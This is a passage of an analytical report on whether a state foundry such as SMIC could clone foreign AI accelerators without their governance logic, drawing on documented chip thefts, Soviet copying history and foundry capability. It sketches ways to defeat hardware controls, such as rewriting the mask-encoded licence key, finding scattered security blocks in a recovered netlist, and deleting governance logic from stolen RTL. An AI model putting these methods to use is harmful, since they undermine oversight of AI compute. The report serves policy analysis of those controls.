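# Could a state foundry make ungoverned copies of advanced AI chips?

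## Governed accelerators and the three routes to an ungoverned chip

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend 950 is a Chinese one. Developers of the largest models need many thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies can make them, so researchers and legislators have proposed governing AI through the chips. A governed accelerator would carry governance logic, which is the circuits and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) that report on, license or limit its use.

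In principle, a state with its own chip factories could avoid chip governance by making an ungoverned clone of a foreign accelerator. It could obtain the design, by theft or by taking apart a purchased chip, and manufacture it without working governance logic. China is the most important case because US export controls already restrict its purchases of advanced accelerators and because it has SMIC, its leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs).

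### How companies build an accelerator

An AI chip, as sold, is an assembly of several pieces of silicon. The logic die, a rectangle cut from a silicon wafer, holds the transistors that do the calculating. The H100 has 80 billion of them. A lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, can print a die of at most about 858 mm² in one exposure. Engineers call this the reticle limit, and the H100's 814 mm² die is close to it. Nvidia exceeded the limit in its later Blackwell generation by joining two large dies in one package.

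Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die. Each stack is a pile of memory dies with wires running vertically through it. Thousands of short wires connect the stacks to the processor, and without them the arithmetic units would often sit idle for lack of data. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that fine, so the dies sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with its own wiring. The interposer sits on a larger base, and the whole assembly is called the package.

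Nvidia designs the logic die but owns no chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, manufactures the die and assembles most of the packages. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Designers first describe what the logic die's circuits do in human-readable code, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, and test it in simulation. Software then converts the RTL into a netlist, which lists every logic gate and the connections between them. Other software places the gates and draws the wires to produce the layout, the geometric shapes of every layer of the chip. These shapes have to obey the rules of one particular manufacturing process, which the foundry supplies in a process design kit along with models of its transistors. A layout drawn for one foundry's process generally will not work at another's.

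When the layout is finished, the designer releases it for mask-making, a step called tape-out. Each mask is a plate with the pattern of one layer, and an advanced chip needs dozens. The foundry spends months printing and etching the layers onto wafers. Engineers then test the dies, package the working ones with memory, and test the packages. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If the design is faulty, the company pays for a respin, which is another round of masks and wafers. The manufacturer also writes some data, including secret keys, into each finished chip individually by blowing microscopic fuses.

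### What governance logic would do, and how much of it exists

Most of the governance mechanisms proposed in the policy literature do not exist in any shipped accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 of them by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Attestation is the part that companies already sell. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a private key. A remote server checks the signature against a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, a start-up sequence that verifies signed firmware, and attestation reports. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for owners of its accelerators, runs such checks daily or on demand, but only on the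 newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia developed the underlying features to protect cloud customers' data, and they offer little protection against an owner who physically attacks the chip in a laboratory.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the signed answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away, and in practice it is closer because signals travel more slowly in fibre. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

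Nvidia's current version is software that the owner installs. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, reported that it was voluntary except for firms seeking official partner status in Southeast Asia, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the software. The service then covered a little over 100,000 chips. The software reports on chips but does not restrict them, and Nvidia confirmed, according to Wccftech, that it contains no kill switch.

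Under a licensing scheme, the chip would need a periodically renewed signed permit and would slow down or stop without one. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which an accelerator with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance. Another design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the die, each able to halt a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand blocks of roughly 40,000 transistors each would use half a percent of the H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that a block this small has room for the defences it would need against electrical probing.

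The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), written for the British research agency ARIA. It puts the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that all traffic in and out passes through. The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that a training run stayed under a given amount of computation, without disclosing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, and because the rules are in firmware, whoever holds the authority could change them later. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the signing key and could also destroy the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on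 security.

Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip metering (counting the operations a chip performs) would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread. If development started at the end of 2026, they would be in widespread use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Any assessment of whether a state could clone a governed accelerator therefore has to consider the foundry it will have then, as well as the one it has now.

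### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal mandate is the US Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of accelerators to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on March 26, 2026, in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing.

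Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on December 3, 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so enactment looked likely, but the act was not yet law in early December.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it might not lead to new circuits in any chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits of the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. The act concerns where exported chips are, and would not license or limit what their owners compute.

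Someone who steals the design of an accelerator on sale today has almost no governance logic to remove. Ungoverned clones would therefore be a concern mainly if licensing or FlexHEG became standard on the best chips.

### Three routes

A state that wants to make its own accelerators outside such a system can copy the foreign chip exactly, re-implement it, or design a new one. The routes differ in how much of the original they use.

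| | Exact copy | Re-implementation | Indigenous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical design | The original's | The original's, with changes | The state's own |
| Layout | The original's, shape for shape | New, for the state's process | New, for the state's process |
| Process needed | A match for the original foundry's | The best the state has | The best the state has |
| Governance logic | Present until someone disables it | Omitted in the redesign | Absent, or under the state's control |
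| Existing software | Usable if the firmware can be made to run | Usable if the chip still behaves the same way | Needs its own, or a translation layer |

An exact copy requires the least design work but the most manufacturing capability. It also includes the governance logic, though this need not stop a copier who controls the manufacturing. In the scattered-block design, for instance, each block checks its licence against a key in read-only memory, and the chip's masks determine the contents of that memory. A copier could presumably alter the few mask shapes that encode the key, substitute its own key and issue itself licences. With a FlexHEG, the copier would leave out the enclosure and guarantee processor and deal with any circuits on the main die that depend on them.

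Re-implementation replaces the original layout, so the chip no longer has to be made on the original process, and engineers can leave out the governance logic as they redraw the rest. This takes much of the physical design work that an indigenous chip would also require. On all three routes, the state would still have to find its own masks, wafers, memory and packaging.

### Clones and counterfeits

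An ungoverned clone can run its owner's work in its owner's data centre without ever answering a challenge from a foreign server. A counterfeit must meet a harder requirement, because it has to pass as a governed accelerator. Its owner may, for example, have promised under a treaty to run only governed chips at a declared site.

To pass as genuine, a counterfeit chip needs a valid signature, which the design files do not supply. The manufacturer writes the keys into each chip after fabrication, so a stolen layout shows the fuses but not their contents. The counterfeiter would have to steal the manufacturer's certifying key or extract keys from genuine chips one at a time. Extracted keys are also of limited use, because two chips with the same identity would be easy to spot in any competent registry. A counterfeit therefore requires stealing keys as well as the design, and a state does not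 need one if it can hide its data centre or never joined an agreement.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list "Secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the flexHEG mechanism" as one way round a FlexHEG system. This covers both the clone and the indigenous chip. They also list stockpiling legal chips that lack the mechanism. They note that such evasion matters only if the system is meant to uphold rules for everyone. If two states only want assurance about particular data centres, a clone running elsewhere breaks no guarantee. But most real policy goals, they rightly add, need some assurance about everyone. To address this, they propose overseeing production and tracking chips from the factory onward, with intelligence agencies looking for violators.

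### Why a state might manufacture rather than tamper

The alternative is to buy or smuggle governed accelerators and disable the governance logic in each. How well this works depends on the adversary, and Ansari separates three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups can also use selective physical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage as it checks a licence. Nation-states have failure-analysis laboratories that can strip a chip, probe its wires and rewire it with a focused ion beam.

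Ansari judges that those laboratory attacks "do not scale", since editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a state. The paper gives no cost per chip, but the reasoning holds up because the work must be repeated for every die, and a large training cluster contains tens of thousands. The exception would be an attack on one chip that exposed a flaw common to all of them, which the owner could then exploit without opening the rest.

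Ansari puts full reverse engineering in the same group, but the argument needs a qualification. Although reverse engineering a chip is slow and expensive, the state does it only once and then has a design that a foundry can print for as long as it has wafers, so the expense falls at the start of the project instead of on each chip. This is why cloning is worth taking seriously as a route for states, and why a handful of working samples would prove very little.

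The outcomes that matter are how many useful chips the state obtains, how soon, and whether it gets more than an indigenous programme would have given it. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated throughput of one H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a chip rated at half that counts as half. This measure ignores memory speed and software, so it can overstate the number of useful chips, because slow memory or poor software can leave a highly rated chip idle.

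Cloned chips would need the same wafers, memory and packaging lines as the state's own designs, so the gain from cloning is only the difference in performance between the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state can produce 100,000 accelerators a year. If its own design is worth 0.6 of an H100 and the clone 0.8, switching to the clone raises its annual output from 60,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents, a gain of 20,000. If the clone takes two years to reach production and the state's own design has improved to 0.8 by then, switching adds no computing capacity.

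## What a stolen or reverse-engineered design contains

A state trying to copy an accelerator might have any of the following, listed roughly from least to most useful: architecture documents, a netlist recovered by imaging a purchased chip, fragments of RTL, complete RTL with its test environment, or the finished layout. A flawless netlist, however, would be more useful than a few fragments of RTL.

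Three publicly documented thefts, from AMD, Nvidia and Google, give some idea of what thieves have obtained in practice.

### Architecture documents

Architecture documents describe what the parts of a chip do, how they fit together and which instructions they accept. They save engineers years of dead ends by showing which ideas work. The engineers would still have to write all the RTL, so the result would be a domestic design that uses borrowed ideas.

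Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents of this kind about the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the accelerator Google designs for its own data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. The category closest to the chip's physical design covered instruction sets, internal specifications and "implementation level details" for the TPU's four main components, including its memory interface and the links between chips. The others covered the wider TPU and GPU systems, Google's custom network card, and the software that runs them. No category mentions RTL, a netlist or a layout.

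Ding founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At his trial, prosecutors argued that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyer replied that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The defence also argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files. If so, a state that wants architecture documents needs only one of those people to cooperate.

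The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and he received a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department has appealed the dismissal (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing too (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). None of these accounts describes a chip made from the documents.

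### A netlist recovered from the chip

A state that can buy or smuggle a few accelerators can try to recover the netlist without stealing anything from the designer. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026) surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and described the usual procedure. Technicians dissolve or mill away the package, then strip the die one layer at a time by etching, polishing or ion beam. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope, in many overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers, picks out the wires and transistors, and traces the connections between them.

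Published work is far from doing this to a modern accelerator. Most papers that name a process node cover chips between 180 nm and 28 nm, generations introduced from 1999 to 2010. Only four cover chips at 22 nm or below. TSMC makes the H100 on a 5 nm-class process.

Errors are the other difficulty. Dust hides wires, uneven etching permanently destroys parts of a layer, and closely spaced lines run together in the image. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip, and that people will always have to correct the software's output by hand. If the software misread one in a million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, the netlist would contain 80,000 mistakes. Correcting them would take somewhat less work than that number suggests, because Nvidia's accelerators repeat the same processing block more than a hundred times and engineers could compare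 the copies to find errors.

X-ray imaging avoids stripping the chip but is slow. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that a laboratory instrument took just over ten hours to scan about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip, and that under two hours might have been enough. If the H100's circuit layers are about 10 micrometres thick altogether, its die holds almost seven million such volumes. One instrument would need more than 7,000 years to scan them all at the first speed and about 1,500 at the second, and it still could not resolve the H100's finest wires. Synchrotrons, which are building-sized X-ray sources, do better. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes imaging a 16 nm chip in Switzerland with a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) 27 nm across, although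 the reconstruction left some of the layers ambiguous.

More is probably possible than published research shows. *CAPTIVE* (2021) lists commercial circuit-extraction tools, including one from the analysis firm TechInsights that has worked on chips from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel. Karadağ and colleagues note that practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain assurance because the equipment costs millions of dollars. A state laboratory may therefore be well ahead of universities. Recovering a complete 5 nm-class processor would still be a much larger job than anything in the open literature.

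If the laboratory succeeds, the netlist it recovers will have no names, comments or explanation. *Highway to HAL* (2019) treats working out what the gates do as a separate stage after extraction. Engineers could skip some of this work by replacing each gate with its nearest equivalent in their own foundry's library, but if the new chip failed, they would have little idea why.

The copiers would also have to find the governance logic before they could leave it out. The licensing design that scatters blocks across the chip may be only a modest obstacle, because software that searches a netlist for repeated patterns could presumably find all the blocks once someone had identified the first, unless the designer had made each one different.

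### Fragments of RTL

RTL is far easier to work with than a recovered netlist, because engineers wrote it for other engineers to read. However, part of a chip's RTL is much less useful than its share of the code would suggest. A team can study one block to see how a competitor solved a problem, and might reuse it, but the block depends on signals and shared definitions from the rest of the design.

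The AMD theft shows that a fragment of a design can be worth little. In December 2019 someone contacted AMD and claimed to have files on its current and future graphics processors. Some of the files appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2020. They related to three products, including the graphics chip in Microsoft's then unreleased Xbox Series X. Alcorn (2020) reported in *AMD's Big Navi and Xbox Series X GPU 'Arden' Source Code Stolen* that the hacker valued the files at $100 million and threatened to publish everything if no buyer came forward. AMD had GitHub remove the files and called in law enforcement. It said the files were test files for "a subset" of its products and were "not core to the competitiveness or security" of its graphics business.

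Engineers who had seen the files on GitHub agreed with AMD, though the company had an obvious reason to play down the theft. In *Here's The Deal About AMD's Stolen GPU IP*, they told Pirzada that the leak consisted of partial files in Verilog, a language for writing RTL, and covered one isolated function of the chip. The code also relied on AMD's internal design conventions, which made it close to useless to anyone else. The engineers were anonymous, and they knew the unpublished files only from the hacker's screenshots. HotHardware's *About AMD's Navi And Xbox Series X GPU Source Code IP Theft* says that ExtremeTech heard the same from its own sources. The price was the thief's own figure, and none of these accounts mentions a sale.

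### Complete RTL and its test environment

Complete RTL makes re-implementation realistic. A team can simulate the whole chip, delete the governance logic from the source code, and convert the rest into a netlist for its own foundry's process. The test environment matters almost as much. It contains the simulated inputs and expected outputs that the original designers used to check their work, and the team can rerun these tests after every change. Without them, engineers who removed a licence check could not easily tell whether they had also broken the memory controller.

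The closest public case is the February 2022 theft from Nvidia. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data, and it released an archive of about 20 gigabytes, according to the security company Deepwatch. *Nvidia Hacked*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the released material as driver source code (including drivers for data-centre chips), documentation, simulation and testing files, and configuration files for the then-upcoming Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This is more than architecture documents, but it does not amount to RTL.

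If Lapsus$ had the RTL, it was in a 250-gigabyte hardware folder that the group said it would publish next. Lapsus$ said the folder held Verilog for Nvidia's chips and full details of Falcon, the control and security processor inside them. Anyone trying to remove governance logic would especially want the Falcon details, since licence checks and attestation depend on circuits of this type. The group demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source by March 4, 2022, according to the ultimatum reproduced in ThreatDown's *Nvidia, the ransomware breach with some plot twists*.

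SemiAnalysis called the threatened release a potential national security disaster and warned that chip firms could even adapt the designs for SMIC's 14 nm process. The warning was reasonable if the folder was complete and readable, but SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the Verilog might be encrypted. A few days earlier, an unnamed source had told Bloomberg that the hack looked "relatively minor" (excerpted in Dissent, 2022, *Nvidia breached by attackers who seem shocked by hack-back*). It is unclear whether Lapsus$ ever published or sold the hardware folder. Even with complete, readable files, adapting the designs to 14 nm would have required a new layout and a much less dense chip.

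A team with all of the RTL would still lack much of what it needs to build a working accelerator. The most difficult gap is the design of the circuits that drive the memory stacks and the high-speed links to other chips. The outer parts of these circuits are analog. They depend on precise voltages and timings, and engineers tune them by hand to the transistors of one manufacturing process. RTL describes how the digital part of the chip exchanges signals with these circuits, but not how to build them.

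| Item | What it does | With complete RTL | With the final layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed third-party blocks | Supply standard functions that the designer bought in | Often encrypted or absent | Present, unless the foundry inserts them later |
| Memory and link interfaces | Carry data to the HBM and to other chips | Digital control only | Complete shapes, usable only on the original process |
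| Timing constraints | Set how quickly each signal must arrive | Possibly stored with the RTL, but need revision for a new process | Absent |
| Test patterns | Reveal manufacturing faults in each die | Need regenerating for the new netlist | Absent |
| Firmware | Starts and controls the chip | Usually stored separately | Absent, except for code in read-only memory |
| Original foundry's PDK | Gives design rules and transistor models | Of little use on another process | Needed to check or change the layout |

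A state with an experienced chip industry can fill most of these gaps. Chinese designers already use SMIC's PDK, and they can write new timing constraints, generate new test patterns, and license or develop replacement interfaces. But each replacement takes time and may make the clone behave differently from the original. For example, if the new memory controller responds differently, the original firmware may not run.

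### The final layout

The layout is the most complete description of the chip and also the least flexible. It is the only stolen file from which a foundry could make masks and print an exact copy without knowing how the circuits work, but the foundry's manufacturing process would have to match the original. The layout specifies where every shape goes, but not the hundreds of manufacturing steps that turn the shapes into working transistors, which TSMC keeps secret.

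The file's value also depends on where the thief found it. Chip designers often work with outlines in place of licensed blocks, and the foundry inserts the full shapes shortly before mask-making. A copy from the designer's servers could therefore lack those shapes, so the thief would do better to steal from the foundry or the mask shop. But the foundry may already have adjusted the shapes in those copies to suit its own lithography machines, and another factory would have to undo the adjustments.

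A state whose foundry cannot match the original process would use the layout mainly to extract a netlist. Software can trace every connection in the layout, with none of the dust, damaged layers and blurred wires that spoil microscope images. The extracted netlist would be nearly perfect, but as hard to understand as any other netlist without names. A team planning a re-implementation would therefore get more from complete RTL, but would also want the layout, which shows how the original designers arranged the blocks on the die.

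None of the three thefts is known to have included a layout.

### What the public cases leave open

None of the three cases includes a documented accelerator built from the stolen material, but this is only weak evidence that such a chip could not be built. The AMD fragments and the Google documents fell far short of a complete design, so nobody could have made a clone from them. The Nvidia theft might have included a complete design, but nobody has confirmed what the hardware folder contained.

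The cases also became public for reasons that would not apply to a competent intelligence service. The AMD and Nvidia thieves advertised what they had because they wanted payment or concessions. Google learned that Ding had pitched his start-up at an investor conference in Beijing, then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. A state that copied Nvidia's RTL would have no reason to tell anyone, and Nvidia might never notice.

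The finished chip might not reveal the theft either. If a company worked stolen blocks into its own design and drew a new layout, the chip would look different from the original under a microscope. To show that blocks were copied, analysts might have to recover and compare netlists from chips several generations newer than those in most published research. Risk assessments should therefore allow for the possibility that a capable state already has the complete RTL of a modern accelerator.

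## What happened when states copied foreign chips

The Soviet Union and East Germany spent more than a decade copying Western processors. They usually produced a working chip, but it tended to arrive four to seven years after the original, and they struggled to make it in quantity.

### Soviet and East German copies

Intel introduced the 8080, an early and widely used microprocessor, in 1974. The Soviet version, the K580, dates from 1978, according to the CIA's since-declassified *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Soviet engineers based many, and probably most, of their microprocessors on American chips, but the CIA found that they adapted the designs to their own factories' processes rather than copying them exactly. They were therefore re-implementing chips even when a whole processor had only about 6,000 transistors.

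The table dates each copy by its first known appearance. Large-scale production came later, if it came at all.

| Original | Introduced | Copy | First appeared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 computers | 1964 | Soviet-bloc Ryad computers | Early 1970s | About 8 years |
| Intel 8080 | 1974 | Soviet K580 | 1978 | 4 years |
| Zilog Z80 | 1976 | East German U880 | 1980 | 4 years |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | Soviet K1810 | 1983 | 5–6 years |
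| Intel 80286 | 1982 | East German U80601 | 1989 | 7 years |
| DEC MicroVAX 78032 | 1985 | East German U80701 | 1989 | 4 years |

The lag for microprocessors grew over time, though unevenly. According to the CIA, four of the Soviet copies that followed the K580 in 1981–83 trailed their originals by six or seven years, while a copy of Intel's 8088 trailed by four.

East German engineers also copied a VAX processor quickly. VAX was a family of computers from the American company DEC, and Western export controls made its 32-bit machines hard to buy in the Soviet bloc. DEC launched the MicroVAX II, a small VAX built around the single-chip 78032 processor, in May 1985, according to Datapro Research's *DEC MicroVAX Family* (1988). East German engineers reverse-engineered the processor as the U80701. A photograph in Chess Programming Wiki's *VEB Mikroelektronik Erfurt* shows Erich Honecker, the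 country's leader, receiving the chip on August 14, 1989. Four years was fast for a processor with more than 100,000 transistors, but the ceremony required only a few working samples. In 1990, the year East Germany ceased to exist, its copy of the whole MicroVAX II, the K 1820, went into series production.

Running foreign software did not always require copying foreign circuits. The designers of the Ryad mainframes wanted to run IBM's software, so they reproduced the behaviour of IBM's computer family and did not need to match particular chips. The Soviet K1801 processors, which appeared from 1980, similarly ran programs for DEC's older PDP-11 minicomputers on a domestic circuit design. They became some of the most popular Soviet microprocessors.

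### Why production was the harder part

The 8080 was fairly easy to copy. Its smallest features were about 6 micrometres wide, roughly ten times the wavelength of visible light, so engineers could photograph the circuit through an ordinary microscope and trace it by hand. Soviet factories could already print features of that size.

Later chips had smaller transistors and many more of them on each die, so a speck of dust or an impure chemical was more likely to ruin a chip. Copying a design does not solve this problem. Soviet engineers often worked around it by splitting a processor into several simpler chips, called bit slices, that each handled a few bits of every number. The CIA attributed the large number of bit-slice designs to weak fabrication. Single-chip processors were cheaper, smaller and more reliable, but harder to make.

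Soviet output was also very low. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet production was a hundred to a thousand times smaller, which would mean about 60,000 to 600,000 chips. Low output slowed improvement. American manufacturers attributed much of their progress on yield to their huge volumes, because engineers at a factory that makes millions of chips soon find out which steps are spoiling them.

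Few yield figures for the Soviet copies are public. The CIA did have production figures for a memory factory in Yerevan, which the Soviet Union bought ready-built from a Japanese company, along with enough documentation to build duplicates. The factory made plated-wire memory, which stored each bit in a wire coated with magnetic film. The Japanese company handed over the factory in December 1976, the same year it stopped making that kind of memory itself.

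The Yerevan factory had a rated capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. So even a complete factory with full instructions could fail because of one bad input. The CIA still thought that ready-built factories or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular technology gap, at least for a while.

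### Recent thefts of production know-how

Two recent cases involve this kind of know-how. Both concern DRAM, the standard working memory of computers.

The first case began at UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that made logic chips but had never made DRAM. UMC hired three people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the American memory company, and put one in charge of negotiating a deal to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. The other two brought confidential Micron files with them, and one used a file to adjust UMC's DRAM design rules. UMC admitted this in 2020, when it pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and accepted a $60 million fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*.

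After a trial, a federal judge in San Francisco found Jinhua not guilty in February 2024, ruling that prosecutors had failed to prove it misappropriated Micron's data (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*). Micron and Jinhua had already settled their civil claims. The case therefore establishes theft by UMC but not by Jinhua.

The US Commerce Department blacklisted Jinhua in 2018, years before the verdict, when the company's $6 billion plant was within months of full-scale production, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. Jinhua could no longer buy American chipmaking equipment, and American and European suppliers and engineers left. Without that equipment and support, the company could not carry out its production plans, whatever it knew about making DRAM.

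The second case concerns Samsung and CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker. Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) on research before it began mass-producing its 18 nm DRAM in February 2016 (Shaik 2025, *Ten ex-Samsung employees arrested for leaking 10nm-class memory tech to China*). That September, a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied the process specifications by hand onto 12 pages and took them out of the company, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. He then joined CXMT.

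Park's notes described a process recipe, which sets out which machines to use, in what order and under what conditions. The fullest account of what CXMT did with it comes from Jeon, a former Samsung manager who oversaw equipment investment at CXMT. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy* reports that Jeon told an appeal court CXMT's first recipe was far from complete. The recipe came together quickly after Park arrived, and the order of its 615 steps barely changed afterwards. In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to install all the equipment for its target capacity at once. Jeon testified that no company could do this unless it was certain the recipe would work, and that he was sure the recipe was Samsung's.

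Jeon's testimony needs some caution, because he denied the charges throughout his first trial and the appeal court gave him credit for his testimony in a related case. Most of the other defendants say they did not know anyone had brought in a stolen recipe. They say former Samsung engineers worked out the process from experience and memory. In both accounts, CXMT got its process largely from people who had already run such a process at Samsung.

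The prosecutions are continuing. A court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison in April 2026 (Reuters, *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026). The Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to five years on October 22. Park remains at large and is the subject of an Interpol notice. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that another former Samsung manager, Yang, who headed CXMT's second development division, is on trial with the team leaders who oversaw eight key manufacturing processes.

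South Korea's Supreme Court has also upheld a sentence of six years and four months for a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim, who had headed CXMT's first development division. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* describes the theft of 18 nm process data and equipment designs. But Segye Ilbo's *‘반도체 기술 중국 유출’ 전 삼성전자 부장 재상고 기각*, reporting the final ruling, describes only designs for deposition equipment, which lays down thin films on a wafer. Kim had set up a Chinese company to build this equipment because he believed no company in China had managed to.

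In all these cases the scarce knowledge was how to make chips reliably, and much of it came with experienced engineers. But DRAM overstates how much this knowledge matters compared with chip design. A memory chip repeats one simple cell billions of times, so its maker's advantage lies mostly in the manufacturing process, and thieves would go after the recipes for it. An accelerator's design is far more complicated and would be worth more to a thief than a memory chip's.

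A DRAM recipe would also be little help in making an accelerator's logic die. The equivalent would be the theft of TSMC's recipe for its 5 nm process. That process relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which export controls prevent China from buying, so a Chinese foundry could learn from the recipe but could not simply follow it.

### China today

Chinese chipmakers are in a much stronger position than Soviet ones were. The CIA blamed much of the Soviet lag on the Soviet system. Central planning left factories short of critical components, and managers had little incentive to risk new technology. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work. Design institutes sometimes produced designs that factories could not make, so engineers had to redo them.

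China's chip companies have commercial customers and much larger production volumes than the Soviet industry had, and they can hire people who have run advanced factories abroad. A Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in newmoney's *Μέσα στον πόλεμο για τα ταλέντα στον τομέα των μικροτσίπ* said such recruits had helped Chinese firms overcome significant technical difficulties while American export controls limited their access to equipment. If Soviet institutions caused much of the Soviet lag, China should do better with the same stolen design.

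But an accelerator is much harder to copy than a 1970s microprocessor. The H100 has about 13 million times as many transistors as the 8080 and also needs advanced memory and packaging. The Yerevan factory failed because of its metals, and an accelerator project has many more inputs that could delay it.

The Soviet and East German lags are still a useful starting point for an estimate. With a lag of four to seven years from the H100's launch in 2022, a copy would appear between 2026 and 2029, and Nvidia has already released two newer generations. A copy of a governed accelerator would come later. If work on on-chip metering began at the end of 2026, the first chips with it would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, according to the estimate that Ansari repeats. With the same four-to-seven-year lag, the first clones would appear between mid-2032 and the end of 2037.

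These dates could be too late if China's advantages over the Soviet Union outweigh the difficulty of copying the chip. They could also be too early, because the list of copies leaves out any projects that failed. The list also dates each copy from the first chips to appear, while a state building a data centre needs tens of thousands. The CIA measured its lags from first deliveries too, and thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead in computers.

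## What SMIC can manufacture: density, yield and wafer capacity

An accelerator clone made in China would almost certainly come from SMIC, the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces chips in the 7 nm class. SMIC's best process, N+3, fits about four-fifths as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process family used for the H100, and about half as many as the process used for Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerators. SMIC can print a die as large as the H100's, but it is much less certain how many would work and how many wafers China could spare for them.

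### Lithography without extreme ultraviolet

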